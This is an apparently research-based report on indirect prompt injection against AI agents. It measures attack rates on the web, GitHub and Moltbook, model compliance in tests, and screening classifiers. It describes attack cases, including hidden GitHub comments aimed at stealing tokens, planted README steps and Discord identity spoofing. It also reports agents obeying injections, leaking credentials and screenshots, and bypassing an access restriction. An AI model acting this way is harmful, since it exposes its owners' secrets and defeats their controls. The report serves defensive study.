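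Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a more alarming report from the security company Forcepoint, describes ten injections that the company found on live sites. One requests an API key, another orders the deletion of files, and a third tries to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint examined, so the ten cases can't be used to calculate a rate, and he offers no evidence that any agent obeyed. The request for an API key may be part of a hacking contest, because it also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", a common name for the hidden prize in such contests.

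Shared wording across sites is weak evidence of a criminal toolkit, because people also copy jokes and anti-scraping tricks from one another. Sewani interprets it as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates covering 95 percent of their cases, but their most common template is a request for random numbers. Google's finding that most authors seemed to be running experiments or pranks fits the web data better than Sewani's interpretation.

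### Attacks hidden in GitHub issues

Attacks on coding agents make up an even smaller share of GitHub posts. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, two thirds of them from June to September 2026. The researchers extracted HTML comments, which GitHub hides from readers, used language models to classify the hidden text in two stages, and then reviewed the remaining items by hand.

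Of the 2,281 items found with hidden text addressed to AI agents, only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or one in every 3.3 million items searched. Another 345 restricted what agents could do, and 374 set the language, tone or format of a team's AI reviewer. The remaining two thirds contained hidden notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents.

These attacks were more carefully targeted than most attacks on the web. In July 2026, someone opened an issue in the Gemini CLI repository that looked like a bug report about API keys. In a hidden comment, they addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by name and told it to copy an encoded version of the job's GitHub token into a variable that a later step might print. More than half of the 43 attacks targeted a maintainer's own triage, review or build agent. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so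 the attacker had evidently read the project's workflow file.

The average rate is misleading for a project that runs such an agent, because attackers who read workflow files can pick out the projects where an agent holds something worth stealing. At the average rate of one attack in 3.3 million items, a project that receives 10,000 items a year would be attacked about once every 330 years.

The count also leaves out attacks in visible text. The method would have missed Khan's attack on Cline, which used an issue title, but it would have found the hidden comment that Guan used against Copilot. The data from before June 2026 came from an archive that contains no pull-request descriptions after 9 October 2025.

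Nakibly and Babo report that the rate of hidden text addressed to agents more than doubled in four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests. Most of this text was harmless, and the projects' own coordination notes grew fivefold over the period, so the increase doesn't show that attacks doubled.

They also tested the keyword method that Khodayari and colleagues used on the web. They searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases and, after some filtering, had 123 candidates, of which 116 were false positives. Many of these were ordinary English such as "new instructions", and others were security reports that quoted an attack. Zhang and colleagues' Moltbook count may include similar false positives, because they also relied on patterns and agents there discuss security constantly.

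### Exposure depends on where the agent reads

| Study | Items examined | What it counted | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 Moltbook posts and comments | Matches for attack patterns, including anti-human rhetoric | 32,900 |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 Moltbook posts | Posts classed as malicious, including scams | 14,800 |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | Pages with a confirmed injection of any kind | 8 |
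| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub items | Hidden text attacking another party's agent | 0.3 |

The definitions become narrower down the table, which accounts for part of the drop, but the differences are still large enough to affect what an owner should expect. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen web pages a day would open about three pages a year that contained an injection. At the proportions above, it would encounter an injection designed to obtain secrets or containing commands roughly once in 30 years. An agent that fetched 15 new Moltbook posts every half hour would encounter about ten malicious posts a day, including scams.

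Neither agent is realistic, because people send agents to pages that suit their tasks, and an attacker can write a page to match those tasks. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that keeps to well-known sites should encounter fewer injections than one that reads pages at random. On Moltbook, a post's position in the feed matters as much as its content. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that cryptocurrency spam could push a new post out of the 15 newest in under a minute, while some posts stayed at the top of the "Hot" list for more than 17 days.

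None of these studies covers private email or direct messages, which outsiders can also use to reach an agent. Attacks like ZombieAgent do not appear in any of the counts.

### What agents did with hostile posts

Zhang and colleagues sorted the replies to attack posts on Moltbook. They classed 4.9 percent as compliant and 7.5 percent as defensive, meaning the agent warned others or reported the post. Another 17.0 percent discussed the post as philosophy.

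The 4.9 percent is based on replies, so it doesn't measure how often agents that read an attack complied. It leaves out agents that ignored the post and agents that ran the command without replying. An agent may also agree in its reply without doing anything, particularly when the post is an essay about freedom. About half of all comments on the platform were exact copies of other comments, which means many replies were not separate decisions.

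Zenity Labs, a security company, published Moltbook posts that led agents to a harmless page it controlled, then logged who visited. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries.

This is good evidence that a post can get agents to contact an outsider's server, because the server received the request. But Zenity Labs couldn't calculate a compliance rate, because it couldn't count the agents that read the posts and didn't follow the link. Counting IP addresses doesn't give the exact number of agents that did follow it either, because several agents can share an address, one agent can change address, and people can open the link too. Zenity Labs claims over 1,000 "agent endpoints" in its summary but hundreds of active agents in its conclusion.

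Opening a link is also normal behaviour for an agent on a social network. An agent that opens links might still refuse to run a script or reveal a key, so the result doesn't show how agents would respond to more dangerous requests.

After its first trial posts on Moltbook, the company tested drafts on its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, and used the results to write the main campaign's posts. The agents largely ignored posts with simple injection wording and responded more to posts that read like ordinary discussion. Tests that use stock phrases may therefore underestimate how often agents comply with an attacker who takes the time to refine the wording.

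### Controlled tests of compliance

In a laboratory, researchers know how many times they exposed a model to an attack, so they can calculate its success rate. That rate depends on the task, attack and tools they choose.

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from the web and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The format made a large difference:

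| Format of the page | Injection followed | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Original HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Converting a page to plain text removes markup that can show a passage was invisible to human visitors. Small models followed 8.0 percent of the injections in plain text. The rates for longer formats were low partly because some pages exceeded a model's input limit and produced no usable summary. Removing the markup would normally also delete injections in headers and comments, so models may have followed more than 3.9 percent of the injections that reached them as plain text.

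Closed-source models followed 0.6 percent of injections across all formats and identified the attack in 25.1 percent of runs. In six runs across the whole experiment, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but obeyed it anyway, much as Okta's agent warned about the token it had just posted.

This experiment provides little evidence about stolen keys, because the models had no tools and most of the injections on the web asked for nonsense or promotion. Nakibly and Babo tested this more directly by replaying their 43 GitHub attacks against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them, or about eight. No model carried out any of the attacks after the researchers removed HTML comments from the input. Removing comments deletes the text inside them, whereas the plain-text format in the web experiment can keep hidden passages and discard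 only the markup around them.

The replay took place offline, so it shows what the models would have tried to do, but not whether each project's permissions would have stopped them. The sample is also small enough that a model that resists all 43 attacks could still have a true failure rate as high as about 7 percent on similar attacks, at 95 percent confidence.

Tests of complete agents give much higher figures. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 205 test cases run on OpenClaw and five products derived from it, covering 13 stages of an intrusion, from gathering information to disrupting a business. QClaw, Tencent's version, completed 85.71 percent of the credential-access attacks when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which is consistent with 12 successes in 14 cases. It also completed 80 percent of the data-exfiltration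 attacks.

Changing the model or the harness changed the results considerably. OpenClaw with Kimi-K2.5 completed 28.57 percent of the credential-access attacks and 20 percent of the exfiltration attacks. With GPT-5.4-Mini, it completed none of the exfiltration attacks but 71.4 percent of the reconnaissance attacks, in which an agent explores a machine or network for an attacker. KimiClaw and OpenClaw ran on the same Kimi model, yet KimiClaw spread to other machines in 66.67 percent of the relevant cases, against 8.33 percent for OpenClaw. A compliance rate measured on the model alone therefore can't replace a test of the installed agent.

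The benchmark measures whether an agent completes a dangerous task, so these percentages don't estimate how often a hostile web page succeeds. Some of the tasks also look like legitimate administration. For example, many owners would want an agent to list the accounts on a machine when they ask it to diagnose a problem. Each category has only about 16 cases on average, so one more success can move a rate by six percentage points.

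Other tests give the agent a legitimate task and place the attack in the material it reads. *AgentCanary* (2026) uses three attack templates and compares injections alone with the same injections surrounded by text relevant to the task. The surrounding text makes the test more realistic, because an attacker's instruction in an email or document usually arrives among harmless sentences.

Tests with fixed templates still don't measure what an attacker would achieve by adapting to the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with an adaptive attacker, run by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan recorded 85 sessions of coding and personal agents and found a place in each where an outsider could have inserted text. Its automated attacker, Shade, then wrote an injection for that place, and the model continued the session from there. An attack counted as successful if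 the model accomplished the attacker's objective.

Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so other models may look safer because Shade is less adapted to them. A recorded session can also make a different model behave oddly, because that model would not have taken the same earlier steps. For both reasons, *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions against comparing models. Every objective had to be achievable in a single turn, which excludes slow attacks like Okta's screenshot experiment. As with the GitHub replay, a perfect score would not rule out failures. With one attempt in each of 85 sessions and no successes, the true attack success rate could still be about 3.5 percent.

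### How repeated attempts add up

A low compliance rate offers less protection when attacks keep arriving. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the agent resists all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 percent per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

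| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | More than 99.9% |

Reducing the success rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps if each attempt takes a lot of money or effort, or is likely to raise an alarm. It helps less on a public page, where the attacker writes the text once and every visit by an agent is another possible attempt. *AgentCanary* argues that moderate success rates on shared web pages and documents add up as agents repeatedly encounter the same planted text.

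The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose 1 percent of agents always obey a post and the other 99 percent never do. The average success rate is 1 percent, but showing the post 100 times to one randomly chosen agent still gives the attacker only a 1 percent chance of succeeding. If the attacker shows it once to each of 100 agents, the expected number of successes is one, whether or not the attempts are independent.

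Real cases lie between these extremes. A model's output varies from run to run, so a second reading of the same text can end differently, but whatever made the model resist the first time still applies. An agent that fetched Moltbook's "Hot" list every half hour would have read a post that stayed there for 17 days about 800 times. Treating those readings as 800 independent attempts would overstate the risk. An attacker who changes the wording after each failure may do better than the formula predicts, because the attacker can learn from earlier attempts.

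A test report should state how many attempts the attacker had at each task, and whether the success rate is the share of attempts the model obeyed or the share of tasks in which it obeyed at least one. A model that fails 1 percent of single attempts is much easier to attack than one that fails 1 percent of tasks after 100 attempts at each, but a table could list both as 1 percent.

### Damage is the least measured quantity

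None of the Moltbook studies measured damage. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that attracted agents with an emotional story about a private key. Its other posts contained instructions for creating a skill that would transfer cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. The researchers did not verify whether anyone lost money.

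Zhang and colleagues looked for leaked secrets and found 572 strings formatted like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents. At least one matched the format of Anthropic's keys. Some may have been real, but a match doesn't show that a key worked, since an example key in a set of instructions can have the same format. A match also doesn't show that a hostile post prompted the agent to publish the string.

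Decoy credentials give clearer evidence than string matches. Liu and colleagues used them to catch dishonest model routers, but their test didn't measure how often injected text makes an agent reveal a key.

Confirmed incidents are also hard to turn into a rate. Successful thefts may go unnoticed, and victims who notice may blame malware or never publish what happened. Even when a theft becomes public, as Cline's did, how the thief carried it out may remain unconfirmed.

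## Judging whether an instruction is legitimate

Anyone counting attacks has to decide which texts are attacks, and an agent has to make the same decision before it acts. The wording alone is often not enough to tell. On Moltbook, an agent following the platform's own joining instructions would do almost the same thing as one following a post that researchers labelled hostile.

An owner who wants an agent to join Moltbook sends it a short message telling it to read a file on Moltbook's site and follow the instructions. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reproduces the file as it stood in January. The agent has to create a Moltbook folder among its skills and download four files from the site into it. It also has to add a periodic task to fetch another file from the site and follow its instructions whenever at least four hours have passed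 since the last check.

*When Agents Talk* reproduces the post labelled hostile, which announces a new skill and asks for beta testers. The post's command uses the same download program and saves a file in the same Moltbook folder, but the file comes from a different server, and the request comes from another user of the site instead of the agent's owner.

The label "hostile" is itself uncertain here. The server's name suggests a security research project, and 10a Labs says its classifications reflect the risk of the content "rather than verified intent". Willison warns that the legitimate instructions would also become dangerous if someone compromised Moltbook's site.

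VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, flagged a similar skill, which installed a task file that sent the agent to a website every four hours for new instructions. VirusTotal calls the site a command-and-control server, the usual term for a machine that directs infected computers, but adds that the payload looked like an art project or a social experiment. The four-hour schedule is weak evidence of malice, because Moltbook's own skill had one. VirusTotal's stronger objection is that the skill made agents prioritize spreading it over their main tasks, which few owners would have wanted.

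### Why a model can't reliably tell whose text it is reading

In the long text that the harness assembles, markers separate the roles, which are usually the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its replies and tool results. Developers train models to rank instructions by role, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model may use information from a tool result but shouldn't follow instructions in it.

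Outsiders normally can't change these markers, because the model's provider controls them, but they can write in any style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model relies on the markers or the style. They put identical passages of ordinary web text inside each of the five kinds of marker, then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only how the markers affected the model.

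They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85 percent with the correct markers, 83 percent with no markers, and 85 percent with the whole conversation marked as user text. In three models, they also marked text written in a user's style as a tool result, and the probes still gave it a 79 to 88 percent probability of being user text.

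So the model seems to infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. A probe shows only what a simple classifier can read from part of the network, so the correct role might still be represented elsewhere. But the probes also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70 percent where they measured the most.

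Even when a provenance label correctly marks a sentence as coming from a web page, the model may treat the sentence as the user's if it reads like a user's request.

### The limit of judging by wording

Suppose a model or filter classifies instructions by their wording alone, and a share p of the messages with a particular wording x are hostile. Allowing x lets the hostile messages through, for an error rate of p, while blocking x rejects the honest ones, for an error rate of 1 − p. The lowest possible error rate for x is therefore min(p, 1 − p).

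Deciding at random doesn't lower the error rate. A rule that blocks x with probability q errs with probability q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This is a weighted average of 1 − p, the error rate of always blocking x, and p, the error rate of always allowing it, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

In an invented example, an agent receives 50 identical setup lines, 40 honest and 10 hostile. A rule based only on the text has to treat them all alike, so it makes at least 10 errors. Suppose the harness can also verify which lines come from a publisher the user named, and that publisher supplied 36 honest lines and 1 hostile one.

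| Rule | Hostile lines allowed | Honest lines blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every line | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Block every line | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Allow only the named publisher | 1 | 4 | 5 |

No rule based only on the wording and on whether the line came from that publisher can make fewer than five errors. To do better, the defender needs another fact, such as what the downloaded file contains.

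Allowing an attack and blocking a legitimate line rarely do equal harm. If allowing an attack does more than four times as much harm, blocking everything is the better text-only rule. The publisher rule does better than both text-only rules over a wide range of ratios, but blocking everything does the least harm once an attack is more than 36 times as harmful as a blocked line. When the possible damage is that large, the publisher's name isn't enough to justify running the instruction.

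Classifiers are still useful despite this limit, because many attacks use wording that honest people don't. The limit applies to wording that both groups use, which attackers can choose to copy. For example, a researcher at Tenable, a security company, posed as an agent on Moltbook and asked other agents for interesting facts about their humans. Some replies revealed the humans' names. An attacker collecting answers to password-recovery questions could have posted the same text.

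### Five questions to ask in order

A defender who can see more than the wording should ask:

1. Who wrote the instruction?
2. Did a principal give the writer authority to direct this action?
3. Does the task need the action?
4. Does the action reach secrets, or leave something behind that affects later sessions?
5. Can someone undo it?

An agent should treat text as an instruction only if a principal wrote it or delegated authority to the writer. It can still use other text as information. Asking the remaining questions limits the damage when the defender has misjudged the writer, so they matter even when the writer appears to be the owner.

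To establish who wrote an instruction, the harness has to check something the writer can't easily change. TechRepublic's *‘Agents of Chaos’* describes a study in which an attacker changed a display name on Discord and opened a new channel with an agent. The agent accepted the false identity, followed instructions to delete its memory and wipe its configuration files, and then handed over administrative control. Discord accounts also have fixed identifiers, so the harness could have compared the sender's identifier with the owner's before passing the message to the model.

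A click may not come from the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports research by Manifold Security on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The extension started certain built-in tasks after a click, but it didn't check that the user had made the click. Another browser extension could therefore trigger tasks that read the user's email and documents. Manifold rated the flaw critical for users who had let Claude act without asking.

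Delegation explains the difference between the two Moltbook instructions. The owner told the agent to follow Moltbook's joining file, which gives that file some authority. The owner also sent the agent to read posts, but reading a post doesn't require obeying it. An owner who asks an agent to join a site has clearly approved the steps for joining, but has much less clearly approved whatever the site may later publish in its instruction file.

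The owner's task has to require an action, because an attacker can always invent a reason for it. ClawHub's *Moltbook API Use*, a security check of a skill in the registry, found that the skill was mostly a genuine helper for posting on Moltbook. But its instructions also included using the owner's private notes as inspiration for posts. Posting requires the Moltbook key but not the owner's diary. ClawHub advises users to keep the skill away from diary and memory files unless they specifically want it to read them.

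Whether an action can expose secrets or have lasting effects depends on where it reads or writes. A downloaded text file may do nothing in a temporary folder but can affect the agent's behavior for months if it is saved in the skills folder. A reviewer should therefore check a download's destination as carefully as its source.

Some actions look reversible but aren't. An owner can delete a downloaded skill or restore a changed file from a backup. But if the agent has posted a password, changing it won't take back data a thief has already copied. The agent needs the principal's confirmation before taking an irreversible action like this.

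### Three hard cases

The questions are easy to answer when a stranger's post asks for API keys, but harder when the text has a plausible claim to authority.

| Question | README with setup steps | Hijacked owner's account | Compromised trusted publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The project's author, perhaps a stranger | Appears to be the owner | Appears to be the publisher |
| Was authority delegated? | Yes, for ordinary setup | Appears to be the owner's own order | Yes, for installing the publisher's software |
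| Does the task need it? | Often unclear | The intruder sets the task | Appears so |
| Secrets or persistence? | Depends on where the setup runs | Often the first useful warning | Depends on what the installer can reach |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, in a disposable container | Not after a secret leaves | Not after a secret leaves |
| Useful safeguard | A container without credentials | Confirmation on a separate device | A version someone has examined |

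A README is the introductory document in a software project, and users often want an agent to follow its setup steps. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) finds that agents with broad privileges treat such documentation as trusted guidance. They followed instructions planted anywhere in README files, including links to further instructions. In one run described in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), an agent told the code editor that it trusted the project's authors, opened the README and completed all its steps, running several Python scripts without reading their source code.

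A user who asks an agent to set up a project is trusting the project's author to specify the ordinary setup steps. The agent still has to decide which steps are ordinary, and the author's documents are a poor guide for this. In 0DIN's demonstration, the malicious step appeared necessary because the software would not run without it. Controlling where the setup runs is easier than judging each step. Mistakenly trusting a malicious author does far less harm if the setup runs in a disposable container without credentials.

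More of the questions fail when an attacker has hijacked the owner's account. In Okta's Telegram experiment, the intruder wrote from the owner's account and chose the task, so the first three questions would not have revealed the attack. The clearest warning sign was that the request involved a token in the Keychain. The harness can require confirmation of such requests on a device that the chat account doesn't control, because a confirmation message in the same chat would go to the intruder.

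Malware can impersonate the user to an agent without stealing an account. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes a malicious script that looked for a coding agent already installed on the developer's machine and prompted it to list files likely to contain secrets. The prompt reached the agent through the channel its user normally types into, so a rule that trusts local input would have accepted it.

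When a publisher is compromised, malicious software can come from the source the user named, as it did in the LiteLLM releases of 24 March 2026. According to *TeamPCP Backdoors LiteLLM* (2026), the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build pipeline used and that the same group had already compromised. A user who asked for LiteLLM that day could have received the malicious code from the correct registry page under the correct name.

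In the invented example, this is the only hostile line that comes from the named publisher. The owner can reduce the risk by trusting a specific version that someone has examined rather than every release from the publisher, though security fixes will then arrive later. Installing the package where it can't reach the owner's SSH keys and cloud credentials, which the malicious versions collected, helps even if the examination missed something.

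### Leaks with no attacker

An instruction can be legitimate and still expose a secret. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two incidents that the security company NordLayer observed. In the first, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

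In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more credentials. It then admitted that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

The engineer had the authority to assign the review, and the project's own instructions pointed to the token. The assistant went wrong by also reading every secret stored beside the one token the task needed. Nobody had planted an instruction, so a detector that looked only for hostile text would have found nothing. Keeping the GitLab token in a separate file would have prevented the first exposure, but it would not have stopped the assistant from later reading the environment variables.

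In the second incident, an employee wanted information from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the company's MCP connection seemed to block access to the pages. The employee asked whether an API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The employee was entitled to direct the assistant but may not have been entitled to override the company's restriction, and people can't delegate authority they don't have.

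TechRadar doesn't report that anyone misused the exposed credentials, and its only source for the incidents is NordLayer, which has a commercial interest in them. NordLayer observed the first incident with AI Scout, a product that monitors employees' use of AI, and TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* covers NordLayer's marketing of AI Scout.

Other researchers have found the same kind of harm on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports an investigation by Glow Labs covering more than 300 organisations. Developers had asked agents to prove that user interface changes worked. The agents couldn't attach screenshots to a pull request from the command line, so some posted them in public repositories. The images included customer billing records and unreleased features.

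The task required showing the screenshots to a reviewer, not to the public. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. The bad decision therefore persisted as a malicious skill would, although no outsider had written the skill.

A user's approval can also lead to a leak. When a developer tells Claude Code to run a command and not ask again, it saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files. Developers who approved running the commands had not necessarily approved publishing them.

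### Better training or no trust in the model

Some developers try to make models better at ranking instructions by source. Others argue that the surrounding software should assume that even a well-trained model will sometimes obey an attacker.

There is good evidence that training helps. In Ye and colleagues' test, an agent with shell access summarised a web page containing a hidden command to send out a file of secrets. Most models tested obeyed in 0 to 2 percent of attempts, although one small open model did so in 26 percent. Willison, who has criticised agent security for years, agrees that the latest models are better at recognising and refusing malicious instructions, but considers them very far from guaranteed safe.

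The main objection is that models may have learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to identify where text comes from. When Ye and colleagues made the injected text imitate a more trusted role, all the models obeyed it in more than half of the attempts. A change of style should not make a model obey a command that it correctly identifies as coming from a web page, but it may defeat a model that has only memorised typical attacks.

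Supporters of training can answer that this finding is about current models and doesn't rule out a model learning to follow the role markers. Developers could even use role probes to check whether a new training method changes how the model represents sources internally or only makes it refuse more of the known attacks.

Microsoft instead concludes from its work on Semantic Kernel that "your LLM is not a security boundary". It advises developers to treat any tool parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. On this view, the code that receives the parameter has to be safe whether or not the model was fooled.

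*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives the example of a tool that returns the user's credentials. The tool's description says that the agent may use it only with the user's explicit permission. This written rule isn't enough, because the model has to interpret it and an injected instruction can tell the model to ignore it. A list of permitted files that the software enforces doesn't depend on the model's interpretation.

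LeadDev reports that a researcher named Fu thinks models may understand broad organisational boundaries but struggle to judge which role within a company should see which information. He wants software to filter the data before it reaches the prompt. According to Cunningham (2026), of the security company Darktrace, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also recommends controls outside the model: giving agents distinct identities, limiting their permissions and monitoring what they do.

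Outside controls "only ever cover the cases someone foresaw", says Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer. The Confluence incident supports him, because the company had restricted one route to the documents and left another open. Software can stop an agent from reading a particular file, but it can't easily decide whether a line in a README is an ordinary setup step.

Strict controls also block behavior that owners like. Willison describes an OpenClaw agent that received a voice message, found an OpenAI API key and used it to have the message transcribed. He gives this as an example of the value people get from such agents, but a security team would want to stop an agent from searching for a key nobody told it to use.

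One proposed solution is CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind. It plans the agent's actions from the user's request and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that software can enforce rules based on the data's source. Willison called it the most promising direction he had seen, but in January 2026, ten months after its publication, he still hadn't found a convincing implementation.

The two positions are compatible in practice. Microsoft itself recommends checking for hostile intent at the model level and monitoring the host in case those checks fail. Training reduces how often an agent obeys an attacker, and permissions limit the damage when it does. A well-trained model can reasonably decide which README steps to follow in an empty container, but the evidence so far doesn't justify leaving that decision to the model alone on a machine that holds production passwords.

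## Screening text before the agent acts on it

A harness can check text before the agent's model reads it. This can stop many attacks early and flag text that needs closer attention, but it can't confirm that an instruction is legitimate, because attackers can copy the wording of legitimate ones.

The harness can screen chat messages as they arrive, and it can screen fetched pages and other tool results before adding them to the model's input. Tool descriptions and skill files need screening before the owner connects the server or installs the skill, since they can influence every later session.

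Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a screen on tool results. It scans file contents, web pages, command output and responses from external tools. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the screen adds a warning to the model's input and passes the result on. This is one of five possible responses:

| Response | What the agent receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
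| Pass | The text as it arrived | A missed attack reaches the model |
| Mark | The text with a warning or source label | The model may ignore the mark |
| Remove | The text without the suspicious part | The task may need the missing part |
| Quarantine | Nothing until someone has reviewed the text | The task waits or fails |
| Ask a person | Whatever the person approves | People approve out of habit |

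Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts pile up. Quarantine suits a skill awaiting installation, because a delay at that point does little harm. During a task, marking flagged text does much less harm than quarantining it if the screen is wrong.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule searches for text of a fixed form. The screen decodes encoded passages and reveals invisible characters, then compares the result with each rule and reports any matching passage. Useful rules match long encoded passages, strings that begin with a provider's key prefix, and instructions to download a script and run it immediately. Running the rules takes very little computation, and a reviewer can see why a rule matched.

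A rule misses any attack that its author didn't anticipate, and it can't distinguish a quotation from an instruction. Nearly all the matches from Nakibly and Babo's phrase search on GitHub were false positives, and the search's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many attacks used other words. Rules are therefore better for flagging text for a second check than for blocking it.

### Injection classifiers

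An injection classifier is a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each passage a score between 0 and 1, and the screen flags the passage if the score exceeds a threshold. Most of these models have well under a billion parameters, so running one on every tool result takes little compute.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen classifiers on the kind of text that an agent's screening filter would receive. The text came from two benchmarks of simulated tasks, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and Slack) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline). Without using a language model, Liu ran the tool calls that solve each task, which produced outputs known to be harmless, then repeated the calls with attacks planted in the data. A third test set, BIPIA, contains attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

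The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught with its threshold set to flag 1 percent of the harmless items in the same test. The last column shows how many harmless tasks each detector would have interrupted at its default threshold. The two judges in the last rows are general-purpose language models.

| Detector | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA | τ-bench tasks with a false alarm |
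|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 67.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 20.9% |
| Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| Judge: Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would have chosen PIGuard, which missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Its training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. It caught 52.1 percent of the outputs with those attacks and 55.8 percent of the outputs with attacks absent from its training data, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs,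 which was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack text in five public sources of its training data.

False alarms also depend on the form of the text. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a banking tool's message confirming a password change. ProtectAI's second classifier flagged 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages but 30.1 percent of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, enough to interrupt 69.1 percent of the tasks. False-alarm rates carried over from one agent benchmark to the other much better than detection rates did. A team can therefore learn a lot about a candidate classifier by running it on harmless tool results from the team's own agent, which requires no attack examples.

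Documentation is especially hard to screen because it is full of instructions. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested detectors on text retrieved to answer users' questions. A ProtectAI classifier caught 88.8 percent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7.0 percent. Meta's older Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0 percent but flagged 69.0 percent of the harmless text, including much of the documentation and how-to material. Liu found that Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged only 5.8 percent of a broader mix of READMEs, emails and web pages. A false-alarm rate is therefore of little use unless the tester also describes the harmless text.

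Screening tool descriptions involves a similar trade-off. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared several configurations of one defence on a collection that included 1,116 records labelled as tool poisoning. One configuration caught 59.9 percent of these records, with 92 false alarms across the whole collection. Another caught 96.9 percent, with 178 false alarms. Raising the threshold to remove the additional false alarms would have lost a similar number of real detections. At least one apparent false alarm was a mislabelled record that asked for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, so developers should read a sample of false alarms before they adjust a detector to avoid them.

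Results against fixed test sets, including all of these, overstate protection against attackers who adapt.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model that the harness asks to assess a piece of text, much as 10a Labs used one to sort Moltbook posts. In Liu's version, the harness gives the judge the user's request and one tool output, and asks whether the output tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. The score is the probability the judge assigns to "yes".

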